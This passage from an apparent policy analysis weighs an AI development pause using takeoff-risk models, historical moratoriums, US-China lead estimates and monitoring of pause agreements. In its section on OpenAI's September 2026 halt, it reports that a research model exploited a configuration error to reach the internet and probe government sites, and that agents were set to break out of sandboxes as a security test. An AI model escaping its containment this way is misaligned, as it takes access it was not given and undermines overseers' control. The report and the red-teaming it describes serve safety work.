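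At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235. If the company keeps using its usual 5 percent of compute for safety research, m is 0.086, and each month removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. The value of the first month is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Using more compute for safety makes the month more valuable, though with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company can learn from watching its deployed models.

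| Use of compute during the pause | Growth of safety knowledge per month (m) | Value of the first month | Month after which waiting raises risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.043 | 0.057 | 14.8 |
| 5 percent goes to safety research | 0.086 | 0.117 | 15.9 |
| 55 percent goes to safety research | 0.186 | 0.255 | 16.7 |

Late in the takeoff period, the value turns negative in every row. By then the model in use is so dangerous that a month of waiting adds more risk than research can remove, and less risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

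A twelve-month pause removes less than twelve times as much hazard as its first month, because each month of learning leaves less hazard to remove. With the usual safety share, a year's pause at the start removes as much as 7.48 months at the initial rate of 0.117 a month, or about 0.875. That lowers cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. This result isn't evidence that a pause would work, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would give 40 percent, matching the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime could cut the risk to about that level.

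The formula is more useful for showing how little safety research must achieve for a pause to help. A month of pause lowers the risk whenever m is greater than w/A. That ratio starts at 0.0017, so research has to remove only about 0.17 percent of later hazard per month, roughly a fiftieth of the rate Gan assumes. By month 15, if the hazards along the path are unchanged, w has risen to 0.051 and A has fallen to 1.05, so research would have to remove nearly 5 percent a month. An early pause can therefore be worthwhile even if safety research is very unproductive, but a late one requires research to be quite productive.

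Catch-up does some harm once safety research works, even if step hazard is proportional to speed. Suppose the company moves its compute from capability research to safety research for a year. If it then repeats its old path at the old pace, the probability of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. If it instead resumes with its usual share of a larger stock of compute, it moves faster, and the probability falls only to 20 percent. The pause in the second case starts six weeks into the takeoff period, which makes little difference. The faster company spends less time at each dangerous level, but it has fewer months to learn before it reaches the strongest models. On these assumptions, the pause still does far more good than harm.

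The benefit of a pause shrinks as safety research becomes less productive. Gan varies this productivity while keeping the probability without a pause at 75 percent. Each pause lasts 12 months, starts at its best date, and includes catch-up.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Fall in probability if research compute moves to safety | Fall if all compute serves customers |
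|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20.8 points | 6.4 points |
| One half | 35.0 points | 8.2 points |
| As assumed | 54.8 points | 12.3 points |
| One and a half times | 65.5 points | 16.7 points |

At a quarter of the assumed productivity, a pause with safety research still lowers the probability to about 54 percent. A pause that sends all compute to customers helps much less, and at low productivity most of its benefit comes from the catch-up effect, which depends on p being close to 1. If step hazard depended more steeply on speed, a pause without safety research could easily be harmful, while one with a lot of productive safety research would have much more room for error.

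Critics who doubt that researchers can learn much from weaker models would question how well that knowledge carries over to stronger ones. Gan tests a version in which half of it loses its value by the end of the takeoff period. In that version, a year of safety research at the start, followed by the original path at the original pace, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 44 percentage points instead of 60. If stronger models also make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time to begin the research moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then improves the result by only three points. The result would fall back to that of a pause that teaches nothing only if a stronger form of the feedback-loop argument were right and early research were almost worthless for later systems.

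The productivity of safety research is hard to measure. Researchers can measure whether a new method makes a model deceive its users less often, but they can't easily estimate from that how much the method lowers the probability of losing control of a much stronger model. They could at least test whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next, which would narrow the plausible range for how much knowledge carries over. Until they have such evidence, estimates that a delay-only pause lowers the risk by 5 points and by 50 points can both be consistent with the observations.

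## What happened when earlier moratoriums ended

Nobody has yet seen a long pause on frontier AI end, so both sides look for precedents in other fields. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for halts that led to unusually fast progress after they ended. He reported that he knew of no good examples.

### Heninger's search for overhang

Heninger imagined a five-year worldwide ban on AI progress that ends completely and is followed by the rapid catch-up that critics expect. To find the same pattern elsewhere, he looked for technologies that depend heavily on one input, as cars depend on engines. The halt had to have a cause outside the field, such as a law or a war, and the rebound had to come from improvements in the input. He excluded fields that stalled because researchers got stuck, since they offer little evidence about the effects of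 a ban.

Heninger used two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden technological jumps added 21 case studies, mostly of record performances. Heninger searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend, and then looked for the causes. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

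The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and speeds rose little until 1963. They then rose sharply for two years, almost to the pre-war trend, before stalling again. The Second World War interrupted record attempts but also brought the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. A jet car first broke the record in 1963.

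This was the only case Heninger found in which faster growth followed a halt imposed from outside, and it fits the critics' account only loosely. The jump came 18 years after the war, when drivers could get jet engines, rather than when they returned to the track. Heninger notes that even the most expensive of these cars cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. In a more important field, someone might have adopted the new technology sooner.

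Optical cables seem closer to the expected pattern of a pause followed by a full return to trend, but they paused for a technical reason, because the next generation needed three major changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. A better example of a ban that ended completely is alcohol, which the United States prohibited from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries continued to produce it. Heninger could not find production costs for the years before and after, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

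Heninger looked at several hundred graphs, but only a handful may have tested the critics' claim. A graph tests it only if it includes a halt imposed from outside during which an important input kept improving. Heninger does not say how many graphs met this condition, and many had no clear trend.

Heninger also argues that overhang should be rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely. The coalition that passed the ban still exists when it is due to expire. Germany's three-month halt on nuclear power in 2011, for example, became part of a permanent phase-out. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI pause would end on time, but it matters for a delay-only pause, which by definition has ended, only if some restrictions remain.

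His other reasons apply more directly. Like Robert M, he thinks a ban could weaken demand for the input. He adds that investors may leave and staff may be slow to return. Racing cars used almost none of the world's engines, so engine makers lost almost nothing when racing stopped, whereas AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips. In that respect, an AI pause should produce less overhang than the pause in land speed racing did.

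### Warships after the naval treaties

A reader of Heninger's essay suggested a case he had missed, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The great powers built hardly any new battleships under the treaty system until it lapsed in 1936. The United States began the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built 27 more, along with over a hundred smaller ones. Aircraft had improved greatly since the 1920s, so each new carrier was also far more useful than one built then.

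Heninger then examined figures for the total tonnage of national navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show catch-up for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power. American tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. But a specialist in naval history persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and seem to be wrong by a factor of ten in places.

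Better figures would not settle the matter, because a country can enlarge its navy by spending more on it. The specialist argued that, with or without a treaty, the United States would have built a great many ships in any war with Japan, and that without a war it would not have had more than 30 large carriers by 1945. The aircraft are a better parallel to AI, because their designers kept working while shipbuilding was restricted, and the navy could use the results as soon as it had the ships.

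### The nuclear test moratorium

The halt on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 has much better records. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put the US government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the powers negotiated a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to begin talks on that date but did not agree to a moratorium. Soviet tests resumed in September and ended on 3 November, and neither country tested again for almost three years. This chronology comes from the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), a history by a former head of testing at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

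The moratorium stopped explosions, but scientists continued to design weapons. Time's *The Atom* reported that some 30 American weapons developed during the halt were still waiting for full tests when it ended. These untested weapons are a close counterpart to the training methods that researchers might store up during an AI pause. But without tests, the scientists had to rely on old data and couldn't check the theories they developed, and Time adds that some began to drift into other fields.

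Small experiments still produced safety knowledge while full-scale nuclear tests were banned. *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves 2020) describes eight tests at Los Alamos in January and February 1960 that had little or no nuclear yield. They showed that some weapons in the stockpile were not "one-point safe", meaning that an accident that set off their conventional explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. The laboratories then worked to correct the fault. A ban on larger training runs would similarly leave researchers free to study existing models.

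The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961. By the count in Ogle's foreword, it carried out 45 tests in 65 days, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. At its average 1958 rate, it would have carried out about six in that time. In the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*, written within a week of the first test, US analysts named technical and military needs as a major reason for resuming. They thought the Soviet military might want to test weapons it had already stockpiled. That would be an overhang in the critics' sense, although the analysts had no proof of it.

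The Arms Control Association has published yearly totals of nuclear tests. The last three columns of the table compare the number of tests from 1959 to 1962 with the number there would have been if each country had kept testing at its 1957 or 1958 rate.

| Country | 1957 | 1958 | 1959–60 | 1961 | 1962 | Total, 1959–62 | Total at 1957 rate | Total at 1958 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
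| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 106 | 128 | 308 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 138 | 64 | 136 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 20 |

The Soviet Union made up for all the tests it had missed, even if the missed tests are counted at its high 1958 rate. The United States tested faster in 1962 than ever before but did not make up for all of its missed tests. Britain hardly resumed testing. Moore finds in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that the British government was very reluctant to test again and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied strongly for it. The three countries carried out 246 tests in the four years. They would have carried out 220 at the 1957 rate and 464 at the 1958 rate. Using the 1958 rate probably exaggerates how many tests the moratorium prevented, because the approaching deadline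 gave both superpowers a reason to hurry that year.

The Soviet Union was readier to resume testing than the United States. Ogle's foreword describes the Soviet series as carefully prepared, and most of the experts Time cites thought the preparations must have taken at least a year. The United States had dismantled most of its testing facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. It conducted an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed, but did not begin its large Pacific series until April 1962.

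That series had serious problems. In early June 1962, the Americans called off Bluegill, a high-altitude test, because a tracking computer failed. On the next attempt, radar lost track of the missile, and the commanders destroyed the warhead in flight because they could not confirm where it would explode. High-altitude tests would have been difficult at any time, but these failures are consistent with the earlier point that a first large training run after a pause may go worse than the developer's resources would suggest.

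The number of tests corresponds more closely to the number of training runs than to the capability of the models, because it does not measure how good the weapons were. The surge shows that governments can return to a suspended activity at several times the old rate if they have prepared for it and feel threatened by a rival, but not that weapon design got back to where it would have been without the moratorium. The surge was short. In 1963 the United States carried out 47 tests and the Soviet Union none, and that year they signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground.

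### Two halts in biology

In 1974, biologists stopped some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had asked laboratories to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later.

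Related research continued during those months, so ideas and techniques accumulated, including better ways to find a particular gene among thousands of fragments. The field then advanced quickly, and by 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. But scientists had first cloned genes this way only in 1973, so there was no established trend to return to, and such a new and promising field would probably have grown very fast without the halt. The strict rules that followed also slowed some experiments, which makes any catch-up even harder to isolate.

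The second halt lasted much longer. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects. The field's tools kept improving during the pause, as reading and synthesising DNA became cheaper.

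No rush of experiments followed. The first approvals under the new review became public only in early 2019 and covered just two influenza groups. There seems to be no good count of such experiments before and after the pause, which applied only to US government funding, so laboratories with other sponsors could continue. Still, the case is a useful counterexample to the idea that better tools must cause a jump, because researchers had the tools but needed permission and money to use them.

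Both moratoriums ended with tighter rules than before, and in neither case was a rival government waiting to resume first. AI companies would also have stronger reasons to hurry than the scientists did, who could publish much the same results a year or two later without losing a war or a large market.

### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its newest models twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first halt, which followed the Hugging Face incident. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs continued, and in mid-August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. It expected its new monitoring to increase inference compute for the monitored work by roughly 20 percent.

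The second halt came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October.

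According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and they also found one in a widely used data compression program. This was a delay-only pause, because OpenAI did not solve alignment in those days, but it resumed training with somewhat better containment.

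Almost no hardware can have built up during the halt, since compute grows by about 1.5 percent in six days at the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales that Epoch AI reports. OpenAI also lost some work. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, says that the company would abandon the affected training run and start a new one, while ChatGPT and its other public services continued as normal. Developers cannot save the progress of an abandoned run for later, although they can reuse what they learned from it. Like Anthropic's six-week delay, this halt was too short and too limited to show how fast developers catch up, but it does show that a company can stop for a specific safety reason and restart within days.

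### How far the precedents apply to AI

A reader commenting on Heninger's essay at AI Impacts raised the main objection to his conclusion. In many technologies, progress depends mostly on research into the technology itself, so after a pause there is no missed progress to catch up with. AI may depend more on compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development stops.

The cases give this objection some support. Land speed records and naval power both benefited from an input that other people kept improving, and both rose quickly once somebody could use it. Nuclear laboratories had designs waiting, and testing surged. Recombinant DNA research depended mainly on methods from within the field and shows no clear catch-up. Gain-of-function research is the exception, because its tools improved but no surge followed. An improving input may therefore be necessary for a rebound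 but not sufficient, since developers also need permission, money and a reason to hurry.

AI differs from all these cases in ways that favour the critics. Chips that serve customers can quickly be switched to training models, whereas drivers had to wait years for jet engines. But AI also builds on its own earlier progress more than most of these technologies do, so extra chips could not fully make up for the progress lost during a pause.

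The nearest precedent may be at OpenAI, where pretraining reportedly stalled for two years and rapid progress followed. Heninger's definition would exclude this case because the stall had a technical cause, and a legal ban might also have driven away investors and staff. But unlike the older cases, the OpenAI case involves an AI developer.

Five cases are too few to give a reliable probability. If we count land speed records, navies and nuclear tests as fast resumptions, and alcohol and gain-of-function research as cases without one, the share with a fast resumption is three out of five. Even if these were a random sample of all possible moratoriums, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share would run from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample is also far from random. Heninger's databases over-represent technologies with long, tidy records, the reader proposed the navies because they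 seemed to fit, and bans that never ended are missing.

The precedents are useful mainly as counterexamples to general claims. The nuclear case shows that suspended work can resume faster than before, and gain-of-function research shows that better tools don't always produce a surge. Both also suggest that the pace of resumed work depends heavily on how a moratorium ends. If an AI pause collapses because one power has secretly prepared to resume, the closest parallel is the return to nuclear testing in 1961, and developers could restart at well above their old pace. If it ends with a review of each project, as the gain-of-function pause did, a slow return is more plausible, provided that the reviewers can withstand commercial pressure.

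## How a pause shrinks the lead of those who observe it

A developer that stops while a rival carries on, openly or in secret, loses some of its lead. A lead is the number of months by which a developer or country is ahead of its closest rival, and a careful developer can spend that time on safety. A company six months ahead can halt capability research, work on alignment and resume before anyone overtakes it, but a company without a lead would have to let a rival get ahead to do the same work.

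A developer that pauses now uses up lead time it might want later, when its models are more dangerous and perhaps more useful to alignment researchers. Critics can therefore object to a delay-only pause without relying on overhang. Even if the pause did no harm while it lasted, it could leave the world worse off if the careful developer then reached the most dangerous stage with rivals too close behind for it to slow down again. This argument assumes that the leader would have used its lead to work on safety. If it would only have tried to get further ahead, the pause does much less harm.

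### When one company pauses

According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stopped alone for six months would probably fall behind at least one competitor. Somebody else would then build dangerous systems almost as early as they would have arrived without the pause. The company that paused might not stay six months behind, because it could learn from the new leader's publications, hire its staff and study its models, but a competitor would now decide how carefully to develop the next systems.

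Anthropic used this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had required it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

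Critics took the decision as evidence that the company does not keep its promises when it faces competition. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

Anthropic's argument is sound if the company is more careful than those who would overtake it. But every company can make the same argument about itself, and if they all do, nobody stops. A promise that lapses when competitors continue also gives the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Amodei does write, in a passage Lifland quotes, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that decision would depend on the company's judgment at the time.

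A company loses less of its lead under milder kinds of restraint. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that following such a rule throughout the takeoff period would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If Anthropic alone followed the rule, it would lose roughly that much time relative to its competitors.

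An economic model supports the worry about close races. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence, and safety, which makes its arrival less dangerous. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The model varies the number of firms, not the distance between them, so it applies to pauses only by analogy. Still, a pause that let several companies draw level could plausibly have a similar effect.

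### How far ahead the United States is

A national pause raises the same problem on a larger scale, and how long a country could pause without falling behind depends on its present lead. Epoch AI tracks the gap between American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index. It also compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated its overall capability from which problems it solved. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes results on hacking skills from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), based on 70 tests of specific abilities. The most recent comparison comes from a commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a LessWrong thread, who looked up when an American model first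 exceeded the Capabilities Index score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Models compared | Source | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American | Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight and closed | Epoch AI | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed, hacking skills | Import AI | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
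| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the US frontier | Commenter on Abu Baker | October 2026 | 6 months |

Developers' own results make the lag look smaller than independent tests do. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a widely used science test, close to the 96 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored only 44 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

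Scores are also hard to convert into months. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models, which could mean a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at four months, which corresponds to 8 index points. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates of the gap in months probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps.

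In July 2026, some observers thought the United States had lost its AI lead over China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was much worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested that Chinese developers' lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricted chip exports and the copying of American models.

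An American lead of four to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate. These comparisons all use released models, but the race depends on the models developers have internally. The true lead could be longer if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

### When one country pauses

A six-month lead does not mean that a rival would need six months to catch up with a country that stopped. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) extends the takeoff model to two countries and gives the follower two sources of progress:

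follower's speed = a + c × g

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, g is the capability gap, and c is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods through publication, imitation, hiring, model copying or theft. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less left to copy, until only its own research carries it forward. If a stays constant, the time it needs to catch up is

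T = ln(1 + c × g/a)/c

The ratio c × g/a is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate from its own research, both at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace would close the gap in g/(a + c × g) months if it kept its speed, and this is how people usually measure the lead. T is longer than this whenever there is any diffusion.

Suppose the lead is six months and catching up takes 12 months. The ratio is then about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's initial progress, and c is about 13 percent a month. The follower closes 41 percent of the gap in the first three months and 69 percent in the first six. It closes the last 12 percent between months 9 and 12.

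The 12 months are an input to Gan's model, based on the AI Futures Project's judgment of how long China would need to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses this to infer how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. With the same 12 months, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 94 percent of that progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81 percent and the follower closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, but nobody has measured either number directly.

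Twelve months may be too long. Gan's calibration gives the follower 13 percent of the leader's research capacity, which corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. But China has bought about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. If it pooled that compute in one programme and used it as well as the leader does, its research capacity would be √(1/7), or about 38 percent, of the leader's. In Gan's results, followers with 27 and 42 percent catch up in 9.1 and 7.6 months, so 38 percent implies about eight months. Chinese compute is divided among many companies, however, which suggests that catching up would take longer than that.

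A leader that loses its lead during a pause can still finish first, because it has far more compute than the follower and soon pulls away again once it resumes. In Gan's calibration, a leader that pauses for three years at the start of the takeoff period falls behind but still completes the period first, in month 39.6. By the same equations, the follower would finish in about month 48. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would finish in about month 32, ahead of that leader but behind one that paused for only one or two years. A pause of up to a year therefore poses little risk to the leader's final position, although the two countries may be level when the pause ends.

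It still matters if the two countries are level, because both then have dangerous systems at the same time. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, and calculates the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The results depend on whether the danger from the second country ends when the first completes the takeoff period. In one version it does, for example because the first country can defend the world against its rival's systems. In the other, the second country continues to the end of the period and its systems remain a danger.

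| What the countries do | First arrival ends the danger | Both complete the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, all compute serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |

Even the pause with no dedicated safety research lowers the risk slightly, as long as faster catch-up does not make each step more dangerous. The second column of percentages is more worrying for advocates of a national pause because it shows that the leader's caution makes little difference if nothing stops the follower from building its own dangerous systems later.

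A slowdown late in the takeoff period can do more harm than a full pause at the start. One rule Gan tests slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. The rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent if the leader is alone, but raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent if a follower is racing behind it. The leader spends the extra months at high capability while the follower catches up with systems that are equally powerful but less safe.

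### Less for followers to copy

The AI Futures Project argues that an American pause would slow China as well. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and use methods that American researchers discovered. During a pause, there would be no newer American models to distil or steal. The group also thinks China might choose to pause too, and that if it did not, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead.

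Indirect evidence suggests that copying matters. Anthropic blames distillation and the evasion of export controls for China's closeness to the frontier, and thinks that stopping both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it has a commercial interest in such measures. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is one reason the model is weak at hacking. If so, copying transfers some skills much better than others, and a follower might struggle to reach the frontier in the most dangerous ones.

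Poor security strengthens the case for a pause. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from able to keep out a major power's spies. If they race to superhuman AI anyway, China could steal the systems soon afterwards, however large the American lead had been. If companies used a pause to improve their security, the United States could have a longer lead at the capability levels that matter most. The group is therefore unsure whether pausing early would use up the lead or preserve it.

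In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion, as better security might do, would lengthen catch-up from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as export controls might do, would lengthen it to 13.3 months. If the leader used all of the longer window for safety research, and if the first arrival ended the danger, the global probability of catastrophe would fall from 29 percent to 18 percent with slower diffusion and to 24 percent with slower growth.

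The reply is weaker for pauses that stop only large training runs. Gan's leader stops all capability research, but under a training limit American researchers would continue to improve their methods. Followers would have no new models to distil, but they could still copy the improved methods if these leaked. A country outside the agreement could then use them in large runs before the Americans could, and the American research would have helped it overtake them.

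The reply is convincing for short pauses. Abu Baker argues that the United States could slow down for a month without risking its lead, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to coordinate. In the example with constant in-house research, a one-month halt lets the follower close about a sixth of the gap. The leader could accept that loss, but it would also learn little about safety in a month.

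### When all pause together

If both countries pause, neither gains capability, so the gap between them stays the same. Gan finds that a 12-month pause by both, with safety research, gives a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. A mutual pause helps mainly because it can last longer, since the follower is not catching up.

But the lead can shrink even if nobody breaks the agreement. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that restarted would close the same capability gap in less time. In Gan's calibration, a follower that secretly resumed on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, while one that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months. The lead also shrinks if the pause ends in an orderly way, but it shrinks less. Both countries then progress faster than before, so the same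 gap takes fewer months to close.

Gan uses the shrinking time to ask how long an agreement can last when either side can cheat. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1.0 from an open race. A country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2, and the country that kept waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors find the secret programme before the cheater has caught up, the other country restarts, and both get the race payoff of 1.0. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, because at 32 percent its expected payoff is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as from a mutual pause.

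The chance of catching a cheater in time depends on how closely inspectors look and how long they have. If they detect secret programmes at a rate of m per month and have w months, the chance is 1 − e^(−mw). As w shrinks, m has to rise to keep that chance the same. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. Gan assumes a loss of 27 per unit of m, so the highest m they will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

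| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

After month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would burden each side more than the agreement benefits it. Both sides could still see that the capability gap was as wide as on the first day. Even before month 18.9, the agreement offers little protection, because a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success.

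Shared safety work extends the agreement. If the follower commits to matching the leader's safety research, and inspectors can verify that it does, the mutual pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. In Gan's example, this moves the agreement's last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### What these dates depend on

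Gan calls the payoffs and monitoring costs illustrative and says that no evidence guides some of them. Changing the assumptions one at a time moves the date a great deal:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
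| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Secret programmes by the leader also get faster | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

If two countries start level and a 12-month head start would be decisive, Gan's formula puts the last date at month 12.4. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, instead of doubling every six months, the date moves to month 17.2. Slower hardware growth therefore delays the date by nearly five months but does not stop the lead from shrinking.

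More importantly, overtaking a paused leader may not be decisive, although the payoffs are set as if it were a strategic victory. In the same calibration, the leader still finishes first after a three-year pause. Cheating would therefore benefit a follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to disable its rival's weapons or computer systems. If only finishing first mattered, a cheating follower would gain little and the agreement would be easier to keep.

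Whether a pause holds also depends on how dangerous governments believe a race to be. Gan's payoffs assume that an open race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If governments instead believed the scenario's own figure of 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, and the follower would know it. The threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race less dangerous, and cooperation could then hold only until month 10.4. If governments put the risk from racing at 28 percent, they would gain so little from a pause that the agreement would fail almost immediately at the assumed monitoring cost.

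The dates are therefore not forecasts. But in all of Gan's variations where an agreement leaves any time to respond, that time is shorter after two years than at the start. This is a serious problem for long pauses, such as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. If compute doubled every six months throughout, the follower in Gan's calibration would need only about one month to catch up by the end. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the follower would need about three months. A breach at that point could succeed before the other side had confirmed it.

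## How a failed pause affects later safety demands

If a pause ends with no alignment solution and no catastrophe, and researchers ask for another a few years later, their chances of getting one depend partly on what people concluded from the first. Some might decide that the danger was never real, others that researchers wasted the time, and others that nobody can trust rival companies or countries to keep an agreement.

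These conclusions lead to different policies. People who think the danger was never real have little reason to accept any safety measure. Those who think researchers wasted the pause may oppose another one but still support better security and testing. Those who distrust the other parties might demand stricter inspections next time or want their own side to get ahead while it can.

### Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire

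*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. The table groups them by what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Items on Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| People stop believing warnings | The pause comes too early and seems pointless; calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows |
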